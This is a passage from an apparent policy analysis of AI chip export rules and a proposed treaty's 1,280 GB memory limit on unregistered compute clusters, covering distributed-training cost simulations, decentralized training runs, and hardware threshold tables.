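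In training, each reading of the parameters serves thousands of tokens, so computing speed matters much more, and the H20 is slow. Its memory capacity still poses a problem for a limit based only on computing speed. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 106 H20s, which together have enough memory for the parameters, gradients and optimizer data of DeepSeek-V3 (about 9,400 GB). That cluster would need more than six years at full speed to repeat DeepSeek's training run, but a developer could divide the work among many such clusters.

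### The dispute over selling it

In early 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The Institute for Progress urged the US government to block the delivery, which would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. It argued that export rules had treated running models as secondary, but that developers now ran them to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. It added that models gave better answers when they used more computing power on each one. Since Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, the think tank also expected a ban to free up manufacturing capacity for American buyers.

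It also made a legal argument. US law already prohibited exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and a data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s without exceeding it. Buyers would have needed around 500 separate data centres to stay within the law. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, input/output bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government thus used memory bandwidth as a criterion in its notice to Nvidia, but did not add a memory test to the general rule.

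Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the government would grant licences after all. The main argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use American chips also build their software around them, and that a ban would push them toward Huawei and help it grow into a competitor. The government later made a similar case for the H200, a far more powerful chip. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

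Much of the disagreement is over whether China has an alternative. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, ran models with about 60 percent of the H100's performance, and that Huawei's stockpiles might be enough for only about a million of them. If so, American chips add to China's supply rather than just replacing Huawei's. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found little sign that sales were creating lasting dependence. Beijing was reportedly approving some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and it kept trying to replace American technology. They expected China to use the H200 temporarily while its own production grew, but warned that strict conditions on sales could shorten how long American firms have any influence over China's AI industry. The evidence so far favours opponents of sales on dependence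 alone, though it covers only a short time and comes from a market that both governments were restricting.

Each time the government limited one property of a chip, Nvidia reduced that property and kept the others. A limit on memory capacity would give chipmakers a reason to design faster chips with less memory, so it has to work alongside a limit on computing.

### Bandwidth limits in the January 2026 rule

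The Institute for Progress had suggested two ways to write a general rule. The first would restrict any data-centre chip whose HBM would need a licence if sold separately, which would reuse existing definitions. The second would add memory bandwidth to the limits on computing, which would be easier to adjust as chips improved. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a version of the second idea, but used it to loosen the controls. Until then, officials would normally have refused a licence to sell the H200 to China. They now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second.

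The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is at about three-quarters of both the computing and bandwidth limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of 20,918, is just under the computing limit, and its bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second is 92 percent of the bandwidth limit. It has 256 GB of memory, over three times as much as an H100, but capacity has no effect on whether it qualifies.

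Other conditions restrict capacity indirectly. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared are eligible, so a manufacturer could not design a new high-capacity chip to qualify. An applicant must declare the chip's memory capacity and explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory then tests samples from each shipment and confirms that the capacity is no higher than declared. Officials could refuse a licence based on this information, but the rule sets no maximum capacity.

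DRAM is the general type of memory chip that includes HBM, GDDR and the ordinary memory in a computer. The bandwidth total covers both HBM inside the chip's package and GDDR on the circuit board around it. If a chip reaches other memory over a link, the exporter must count that traffic either in this total or in a separate figure for the chip's links, so exporters can't leave it out by relabeling it. The capacity that exporters must declare, however, includes only "copackaged" memory. A drafter who used this term in a capacity limit would exclude the GDDR in every gaming card, perhaps without meaning to.

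A tariff announced the day before the rule took effect used the same two measures to pick out individual products. According to Mondaq (2026), the 25 percent charge applies to chips in either of two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB per second

The H200 falls in the lower band and the MI325X in the higher one. The H100 falls outside both because its bandwidth is 3,350 GB per second. TPP alone could not have separated it from the H200, since the two chips have almost exactly the same TPP.

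### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that sell a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is closer to a cluster threshold than earlier export rules because it adds up the performance of many chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The total can come from one data centre or from several that pool their resources, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading linked chips over different sites.

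The threshold does not account for memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch a count of about 750 H100s or H200s for 12 million TPP. The exact number is 758 of either, which would hold about 61,000 GB as H100s or 107,000 GB as H200s. A data centre with A100s could provide 2,403 of them within the same limit, with about 192,000 GB. The same gap allows fifty A100s to pass under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but here the scale is 47 times as large.

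The rule covers chips in the main export category for AI hardware but leaves out the part of that category for HBM sold separately, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. That omission is reasonable, since nobody can rent out memory chips on their own. The rule's treatment of slower processors matters more. In 2025 the Institute for Progress placed the H20 outside this category, in older categories with looser controls. If its classification has not changed, H20s do not count toward the 12 million, however many a data centre has.

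### Data-centre chips and gaming cards

Gaming cards complicate all these measures because some are fast enough to exceed the limits on computing speed. Export law applies lighter rules to chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the fastest cards need a licence exception, which the bureau can refuse for a particular card or buyer. The report recommends refusing it for companies already on US blacklists and for any future gaming card that proves well suited to large AI workloads.

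A test of purpose relies on what the maker intended and advertised, even though the risk comes from how the buyer uses the chip. Nvidia's software licence forbids the use of its gaming cards in data centres, but IAPS found evidence that Chinese companies were using them there anyway for small and medium-sized AI work. A technical definition would avoid arguments about intent, and IAPS thought regulators should eventually adopt one. However, it knew of no proposal that was good enough, because chip designers could adjust their products to avoid any technical limit. It recommended keeping the test of purpose until someone found a better definition.

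Consumer and data-centre hardware are hard to separate by memory. A limit of 50 GB per chip would separate the RTX 5090 from the H100, but it would also count the DGX Spark as data-centre hardware. A bandwidth limit or a test for HBM would count the DGX Spark as consumer hardware, but a company could then build a data-centre chip with a large amount of cheaper memory and have it treated as a consumer product.

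One part of export law does use the presence of HBM as a clue to a chip's purpose. Under the January 2025 rule on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, a foundry must presume that certain advanced chips exceed the TPP limits and are meant for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes ways to overcome this presumption, one of which is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for chips without HBM. The November 2026 rule closed some of these routes for designers in certain countries. HBM affects only how much evidence the foundry needs and does not by itself decide whether a chip is controlled, so a mistake is less serious than it would be in a definition.

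A test of purpose is less necessary in a cluster rule than in an export rule. Export officials must classify a card before anyone has used it, whereas an inspector can see how many cards an owner has installed together and how much memory they hold. If a drafter copied the exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, a warehouse with thousands of gaming cards would remain exempt because Nvidia had marketed them for gaming. The drafter should also define capacity as the memory actually installed, because the figure on the original datasheet may be too low. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards with upgraded memory chips.

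## Setting the number: the 1,280 GB proposal and its estimated effect

MIRI set its memory limit at 1,280 GB because that is the combined memory of 16 H100s, the number it already used for its limit on computing speed. The figure isn't based on how much memory a dangerous model would need, so any argument for it must first justify the 16-H100 limit.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The ban starts slightly below the amount of computing used to train strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues describe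 their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

The limit on clusters is meant to make the ban enforceable. Each country would have 120 days to find every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips above the limit, and move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find sites with 10,000 chips easily, but that sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

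The two-year estimate assumes that a developer has only one cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, had already warned of "compute structuring", in which developers split a training run into smaller pieces to stay under a threshold. The draft tries to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between their host computers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because almost no connection outside a data centre is that fast, and developers considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training. The third condition makes secret distributed training illegal at any connection speed, but an inspector who found one small cluster would still have to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

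Ordinary internet connections are too slow for the standard training method, in which clusters exchange updates after every batch of text. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over the internet would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo and its successors exchange far less data, which makes distributed training possible over slow connections. Small clusters of chips like the A100 therefore become a practical way around a limit on computing speed alone.

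MIRI therefore added a memory limit in April 2026. A cluster is now covered if it has "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", so it can qualify by exceeding either the speed limit (the compute test) or the memory limit (the memory test).

The wording still needs work. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing speed, so "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" makes sense only because a later sentence gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 GB. Article V, which contains the duty to declare clusters, still describes a covered cluster as one with "capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents", so the owner of a slow cluster with a lot of memory could argue that the duty does not apply.

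### How the simulator works

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a distributed training run would cost a developer who kept every cluster within the compute test. It assumes internet connections of 100 megabits per second and a training time of up to 740 days. The time limit comes from a formula by Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a very long training run isn't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better technology will finish first. At current growth rates, the limit on a run's length is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the agreement would slow growth to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, which raises the limit to about two years.

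The simulator then discounts the computing that the chips perform:

C_local = C × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C is the number of operations the chips perform. C_local is the amount of computing that would have the same effect in a single data centre, and η is the efficiency of distributed training, between 0 and 1. It is the product of up to four factors:

- **Infrequent synchronisation.** The copies of the model drift apart during the H training steps between exchanges. The factor is 1 − α log₁₀(H). For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so with 50 steps the factor is about 0.91.
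- **Compression.** Clusters shrink their updates before sending them, which makes the updates slightly inaccurate. Rahman assumes that shrinking them 150-fold costs only 1 percent.
- **Divergence between copies.** Copies that train on different text can improve in different ways, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. This is usually the largest loss, with a factor between 0.15 and 0.90. It gets worse with more copies and is milder for larger models.
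- **Splitting the model.** If several clusters share one copy, they must also compress the activations that they send each other. This factor applies only in that case.

The last step applies a penalty, χ, based on the Chinchilla scaling law, for training a model of the wrong size. C_quality is the amount of computing a developer would need to train an equally good model in a single data centre if they could choose the best model size.

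For a target of 10^25 FLOP, the cheapest option has an efficiency of 0.37, so the chips must perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. The model has 160 billion parameters, too few for that much training, so χ is only 0.625. The trained model is as good as one of ideal size trained with about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

These are Rahman's results with the compute test alone:

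| Target for C_local | C_quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ban) | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU threshold) | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (the Californian threshold) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The cheapest option for the first target slightly exceeds it. After that, extra money buys less and less C_quality. The fourth target costs more than eight times as much as the third, but its C_quality is less than twice as high.

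### What the memory test adds

The memory test lowers the size of the largest model that an unregistered cluster can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer can overtrain a smaller model, or split a larger one among several clusters and accept the losses from compression. Rahman estimates that matching the quality of the original model would take about five times as many clusters, and that the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model would rise by roughly 50 percent.

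If five times as many clusters cost 1.5 times as much in total, each one costs about 30 percent of what it did before. That is plausible if the developer keeps the same type of chip, because cutting a cluster's memory from 4,000 to 1,280 GB means removing about two-thirds of its chips.

MIRI's April post gave a higher estimate, that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The May paper's figure of 50 percent is the better one to use because it refers to a specific amount of training, whereas the post summarised research that was still unpublished. In the post, MIRI also expected a secret training run to need tens of thousands of clusters, but in the paper even the run at 10^26 FLOP needs fewer than 5,000. The run at 10^25 needs 34 without the memory test, and a fivefold increase would bring that to about 170. The smaller number matters for enforcement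 because 170 small sites are much harder to find than some of 10,000.

One sentence in the paper gives the registration threshold as 4,000 GB instead of 1,280 GB, and says that clusters at or above it usually have 17 or more chips. The 4,000 GB figure is almost certainly a mistake, because seventeen H100s have only 1,360 GB, which fits a threshold of 1,280 GB. Its likely source is the fifty A100s that prompted the amendment, which have 4,000 GB in total. If a government copied the 4,000 GB figure into law, an unregistered cluster could train a model with up to about 285 billion parameters, three times as many as MIRI intends.

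A bigger problem is that the memory test does not raise the cost of every training run. In Rahman's results, the cheapest hardware for 10^24 FLOP already fits within 1,280 GB per cluster, so breaking the draft's ban would still cost $1.6 million. The test also adds no cost at 10^26 FLOP, where the developer splits the model among clusters anyway. It raises costs mainly in between, from about the scale of DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.1 405B. Even there, the effect depends on internet speed. At 300 megabits per second, the cheapest option for 10^25 FLOP also fits within the limit, although the resulting model is somewhat worse.

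A 50 percent increase would bring the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model to about $46 million, which would not deter a government or a large company. Rahman's case for the test depends more on the number of clusters. Each additional site needs equipment, premises and staff, which gives inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to expose the operation. MIRI's post said the amendment closes the loophole, but the paper says only that it makes evasion more expensive and complicated. Rahman rates the memory test as moderately effective against both governments and other developers, with a low burden on everyone else. Rahman rates a chip-location registry as more effective against non-government developers.

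### Uncertainties in the estimate

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulator extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the thresholds in current laws and proposals, but much less confident about exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. For example, if a developer splits each model among eight clusters in a network of 2,000, a cautious assumption about compression losses cuts C_quality by 49 percent.

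The estimated effect of the memory test is more uncertain than the claim that evasion is possible. The test forces a developer to train more copies of a smaller model, and both changes increase the loss from divergence. This loss is the largest factor in the simulator, and nobody has measured it with hundreds of copies. The test would be a weaker obstacle than estimated if copies diverge less than Rahman assumes, and a stronger one if they diverge more.

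Rahman also assumes that the developer never runs out of good training text. This probably makes the memory test look weaker than it is, because a smaller model needs more text to use the same computing. At 10^25 FLOP, a model with 250 billion parameters would train on 6.7 trillion tokens and one with 91 billion on 18 trillion, before counting the extra text that inefficient training uses.

### Published training runs as a check

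The best real-world check on the simulator is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI and the Canadian research institute Mila trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what the draft agreement would allow. About 20 participants supplied the chips, according to the newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*).

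Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps and then sent its changes to the others. To save bandwidth, it divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block as 32-bit numbers would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The participant saved most of what it left out and added it to the next round, so little information was lost.

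The results support Rahman's assumptions about communication. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, and Rahman raised the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold because of this run. Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data centre. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent to Llama 2's 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent to Llama 2's 84.3. Two earlier models trained over the internet, with 10 and 40 billion parameters, had scored 32.7 and 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

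Rahman counts the match with Llama 2 as confirmation of the simulator, but it is weak evidence about the loss from distributed training. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods. Better training data could have made up for a substantial loss of efficiency in the distributed run. That run also used about 20 copies, only slightly more than the 16 to which Rahman fitted the simulator, so it provides little evidence about runs with hundreds of copies.

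Covenant-72B did not stay within the proposed limits either. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. By Rahman's figures for that generation of chips, eight have about 1,540 GB of memory and the speed of 18 H100s, so every participant would have had to register under both tests. A model of this size could fit in 1,280 GB, but nobody has published a run that trained one under that limit.

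Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run of its kind is also disputed. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. The comparison is by parameter count, which does not show how much training the model received. The company has since begun retraining the model in public and promises to release it.

Newer projects test whether each participant needs to hold the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Pluralis divided the model into seven parts, and each of the 330 contributed machines held only one. The method shrinks the data passing between parts about a hundredfold. The system processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place, and the model's final training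 error was close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. This direct comparison is better evidence about quality than the comparison with Llama 2, though it covers a much smaller model.

Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos ran a similar test with a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 parts. It ran at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent system in a data centre, using connections around ten times as fast as Rahman assumes. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At that pace, reaching the 2 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends would take about ten years. The test shows that the method works at this size, but not that it produces a good model.

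| Run | Parameters | Training text | Computing | Held by each participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | the whole model |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | one of 7 parts |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | one of 16 parts |

Runs that split the model matter because the memory test is strongest when every cluster has to hold a full copy. Rahman's simulator lets developers split models but assumes that doing so lowers quality. If Pluralis's result holds for models ten or a hundred times as large, the loss is smaller than Rahman's cautious assumption, and the memory test would add less to the cost. A single developer would also have an easier task than Pluralis, which had to cope with volunteers who joined and left throughout the run.

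### Whether 16 H100s is the right size

The main objection to the number is that it is too low. One commenter pointed out that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform. Models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter thought a limit would be strict enough if an unmonitored cluster needed 50 years to train one. With an allowance for algorithms becoming ten times as efficient, this gives a limit of 64 H100s.

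The drafters replied that the agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that training with 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of an H100. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to set the ban. If 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold, a limit of 64 H100s is too high, because a single unmonitored cluster could reach that threshold in six months. A government that wanted only to prevent models larger than today's could reasonably choose 64 or more.

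The memory limit makes the choice of size more important. If it rises in step with the compute limit, the compute-optimal run grows with the square of the limit:

| Limit | Memory | Largest model at 14 bytes per parameter | Compute-optimal run | Time for one cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 46 billion | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 years |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 91 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
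| 64 H100s | 5,120 GB | 366 billion | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 months |

Raising only the compute limit would make no difference to H100 owners, since a seventeenth chip would still exceed the 1,280 GB memory limit. A government that wants a limit of 64 H100s would have to raise both.

Scher and colleagues say that the limit might instead have to fall, for example to 8 H100s. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability drops threefold every year. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. The agreement also restricts research on better algorithms, partly because no fixed limit would last long otherwise.

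According to the draft's notes, memory still matters less than computing speed. This is true of a single cluster, because a slow cluster with a lot of memory would take far too long to train a large model. It is not true of a network of clusters that pool their speed. It therefore makes sense to add the memory test to the compute test, but not to replace the compute test with it.

### Limiting memory and network links together

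A memory limit is much more powerful if a regulator can also slow the links between clusters. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes this for declared data centres that are supposed to run finished models without training new ones. The company is developing the system, so it has an interest in the result. The operator would divide the chips into pods, each with just enough memory to run the largest permitted model. Equipment at the edge of each pod would limit the pod's traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, and a router would send users' requests to pods at random.

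Lucid's example is a pod of 72 chips with 13.5 TB of HBM, enough to run a model with 6 trillion parameters. If the operator secretly tried to train a model ten times as large, the model's data would take up 480 TB, even with a training recipe that needs only 8 bytes per parameter. Counting the host computers' memory, it would fill 16 pods, and every token would have to cross between pods 30 times. At the chips' normal training speed, this would produce about 2.9 gigabytes of traffic per second per pod, roughly 24 times what the link can carry. Because of the random routing, only about one message in 16 would reach a pod that holds the right part of the model. Together, the link's limit and the random routing would slow training by a factor of about 370.

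Lucid Computing gives 350 as a conservative minimum and considers 1,000 to 10,000 more likely. These figures come from an analysis by an AI research tool, and the company has not yet built or tested the system. Still, the general idea fits Rahman's results. In the simulator, cutting connections from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model from $31 million to $2.8 billion, far more than the 50 percent effect in the memory test. Rahman rejects bandwidth limits for unregistered clusters because a government would have to slow ordinary internet connections to enforce them. In a declared data centre, however, inspectors can control the links directly.

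However, Lucid's design would not enforce the draft's ban on training, because it targets models larger than the current frontier and does not restrict training within a single pod. One pod has more than ten times the memory that MIRI's limit allows an unregistered cluster, and it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days at the training speed Lucid assumes.

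## Testing the definition against real hardware

The 1,280 GB limit is unclear because MIRI's amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which the draft agreement doesn't define, and MIRI's own explanations describe something narrower. If the term is read broadly, the owner of fourteen workstation cards or three desktop computers would have to register them, but under the narrower reading the same owner could buy many more without registering any.

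### Two readings of "accelerator memory"

The limit's supporters describe it as a limit on HBM. MIRI's April post says it applies to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of "high-bandwidth memory", and Rahman recommends a threshold of "1,280 GB HBM". Rahman also expects the limit to exempt rendering farms, the banks of computers studios use to produce animation, because their cards use GDDR. On this reading, GDDR and unified memory don't count toward the limit.

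The agreement's wording supports reading "accelerator memory" as more than high-bandwidth memory. Article VI, on monitoring chip factories, uses the term "high-bandwidth memory (HBM)", so a lawyer could argue that Scher and colleagues would have used it in the definition of a cluster too if they had meant only HBM there. In its ordinary sense, "accelerator memory" also includes the GDDR on a gaming card and the unified memory in a desktop computer, because the accelerator reads both directly at full speed.

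The broader reading fits the limit's purpose better, because a model's parameters take up the same number of bytes in any kind of memory, but the HBM reading fits MIRI's promise that the limit would be a small burden.

The draft's definition of an AI chip does not make clear whether gaming cards count. It covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and lists GPUs among them. Hardware designed for other purposes may also count if owners can effectively repurpose it. Gaming cards are GPUs, but Nvidia did not design them primarily for AI. According to the draft's notes, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and the test is computing speed instead. Chips need monitoring if their owner could use them for AI and their combined speed exceeds the limit. One of the drafters has written that desktop GPUs marketed for AI would probably count, but left the details to the technical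 body that would run the agreement.

When speed was the only test, it was enough to exclude unsuitable chips, because few clusters of them would be fast enough to exceed the limit. A memory test does not reliably exclude unsuitable hardware, because an ordinary database server can have more than 1,280 GB of memory, and its main processor can run an AI model, though slowly. Only the word "accelerator" keeps such servers outside the rule, so the agreement has to define it.

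Some newer hardware makes it harder to separate accelerator memory from host memory. NVIDIA lists 20 TB of GPU memory for its DGX GB300, a rack of 72 GPUs, but 37 TB of "total fast memory". The other 17 TB belongs to the rack's main processors. According to NVIDIA (2025), the GPUs can reach it over a link that carries up to 900 GB per second, about a ninth of the speed of their own HBM. The rack is far above the limit with or without this memory, but for a small server with the same design, whether the owner has to register could depend on whether it counts.

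A drafter who means HBM should not rely on the phrase "high-bandwidth memory", because manufacturers use it loosely. Apple (2026) advertises "high-bandwidth unified memory" in its M5 Ultra chip, and NVIDIA uses "high-bandwidth memory" for the GDDR in a workstation card. It would be safer to refer to stacked memory inside the chip's package, or to the industry standard for HBM.

### Which limit a cluster reaches first

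Suppose a cluster has n identical chips, each with m gigabytes of memory and a speed of h H100-equivalents. The agreement covers the cluster if it meets either condition:

Compute test: n × h > 16

Memory test: n × m > 1,280

As a cluster of identical chips grows, it meets the memory test first if m/h, the chip's memory-to-compute ratio, is above 80 GB, and the compute test first if the ratio is below 80 GB. Because chips are added whole, a single chip can also push the cluster past both thresholds at once. For a mixed cluster, the ratio is total memory divided by total speed. The ratio also indicates how much the memory test adds, because under the compute test alone, an unregistered cluster can have total memory of up to 16 times the ratio.

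The table applies both tests to nine products. It converts speed to H100-equivalents through TPP, using peak speeds without sparsity from NVIDIA, AMD and other specifications. The last two columns give the smallest number of units that exceeds each limit.

| Hardware | Type of memory | Memory | H100-equivalents | GB per H100-equivalent | Units to exceed compute limit | Units to exceed memory limit |
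|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 80GB | HBM | 80 GB | 0.32 | 254 | 51 | 17 |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 1.00 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM | 141 GB | 1.00 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| AMD MI325X | HBM | 256 GB | 1.32 | 194 | 13 | 6 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | HBM | 288 GB | 3.79 | 76 | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | GDDR | 32 GB | 0.42 | 76 | 38 | 41 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | GDDR | 96 GB | 0.51 | 188 | 32 | 14 |
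| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, altered to 48 GB | GDDR | 48 GB | 0.33 | 144 | 48 | 27 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | Unified | 512 GB | about 0.14 | about 3,600 | about 114 | 3 |

Two rows are partly estimates. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 with 24 GB, and the figures for the altered version are based on assuming that a workshop doubles the memory without changing the card's speed. Apple (2026) gives the Mac Studio's memory but not its operations per second, so the table's speed is based on an estimate for the M5 Max. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (tzakharko) took measurements from a phone chip with five graphics cores and scaled them up to the M5 Max's 40, which gave 70 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips, so its speed should be about 140 trillion.

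Most of this hardware meets the memory test before the speed test. Eight MI325Xs, the number in a standard AMD server, hold 2,048 GB but have a speed of only 10.6 H100-equivalents, so only the memory test covers them. Four Mac Studios also hold 2,048 GB, and Apple advertises clusters of four that share their memory to run large models. Their combined speed is about 0.6 H100-equivalents, so a limit based only on memory treats them the same as an AMD server that is nearly 19 times as fast.

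The ratio also varies widely among chips from other companies. By Rahman's figures, it is about 200 GB for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 210 GB for the 910C. Google's TPUs range from 35 GB for the v6e to 205 GB for the v5p, with the v5e at almost exactly 80 GB. The draft lists a cluster of 32 TPU v6e chips as an example of what it covers. That cluster has only 1,024 GB of memory, but its speed is about 30 H100-equivalents. The draft's other examples also exceed the compute limit, so none of them is a cluster that only the memory test would catch.

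### Borderline cases

Even for the H100, which defines both limits, the result depends on which score officials use. Sixteen H100s are supposed to be exactly at the compute limit, and with 16-bit numbers they are, with a combined TPP of 253,184. But the H100's 8-bit score is slightly higher, so if officials use the highest score, as the US export rule does, sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,312 and exceed the limit by 128. *Article II*, an earlier version of the treaty published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, rounded the H100's score up to 15,840. That put the limit at 253,440, just high enough to avoid the problem.

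Leaving "gigabyte" undefined similarly affects the memory test. If a gigabyte means one billion bytes, fifteen H100s already exceed 1,280 GB. The simplest fix would be to state that sixteen H100s do not form a covered cluster.

For the RTX 5090, the result depends on how officials measure speed. The card multiplies 16-bit numbers at 419 trillion operations per second if it adds up the results in 16 bits, but at only 209.5 trillion if it adds them up in 32 bits, which is more accurate and more common in training. Its TPP is 6,704 in either case, because its 4-bit speed produces that score even with 32-bit sums. By this measure, the compute test covers clusters of 38 or more cards, and the memory test covers clusters of 41 or more. But the draft defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed, which is measured with 32-bit sums. On that basis, a 5090 is only 0.21 H100-equivalents, its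 memory per H100-equivalent rises to 151 GB, and the compute test covers only clusters of 76 or more cards.

The choice of precision also matters for data-centre chips. Blackwell Ultra performs 15 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. Its predecessor performs 2.25 quadrillion with 16-bit numbers, according to Rahman. If Blackwell Ultra is no faster than that at 16 bits, the compute test would apply starting at eight chips instead of five, and the ratio would be 127 GB instead of 76 GB.

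Nvidia's specification for the DGX GB300 rack could also mislead an official. It lists an 8-bit speed of 720 quadrillion operations per second, described in a footnote as being without sparsity. At that speed, each chip would have a TPP of 80,000, and four chips would exceed the compute limit. The footnote is probably a mistake, because Nvidia's data-centre chips normally process 8-bit numbers at twice their 16-bit speed, which here would be about half the listed figure. A regulator would need its own list of scores rather than leaving owners to work them out from product pages.

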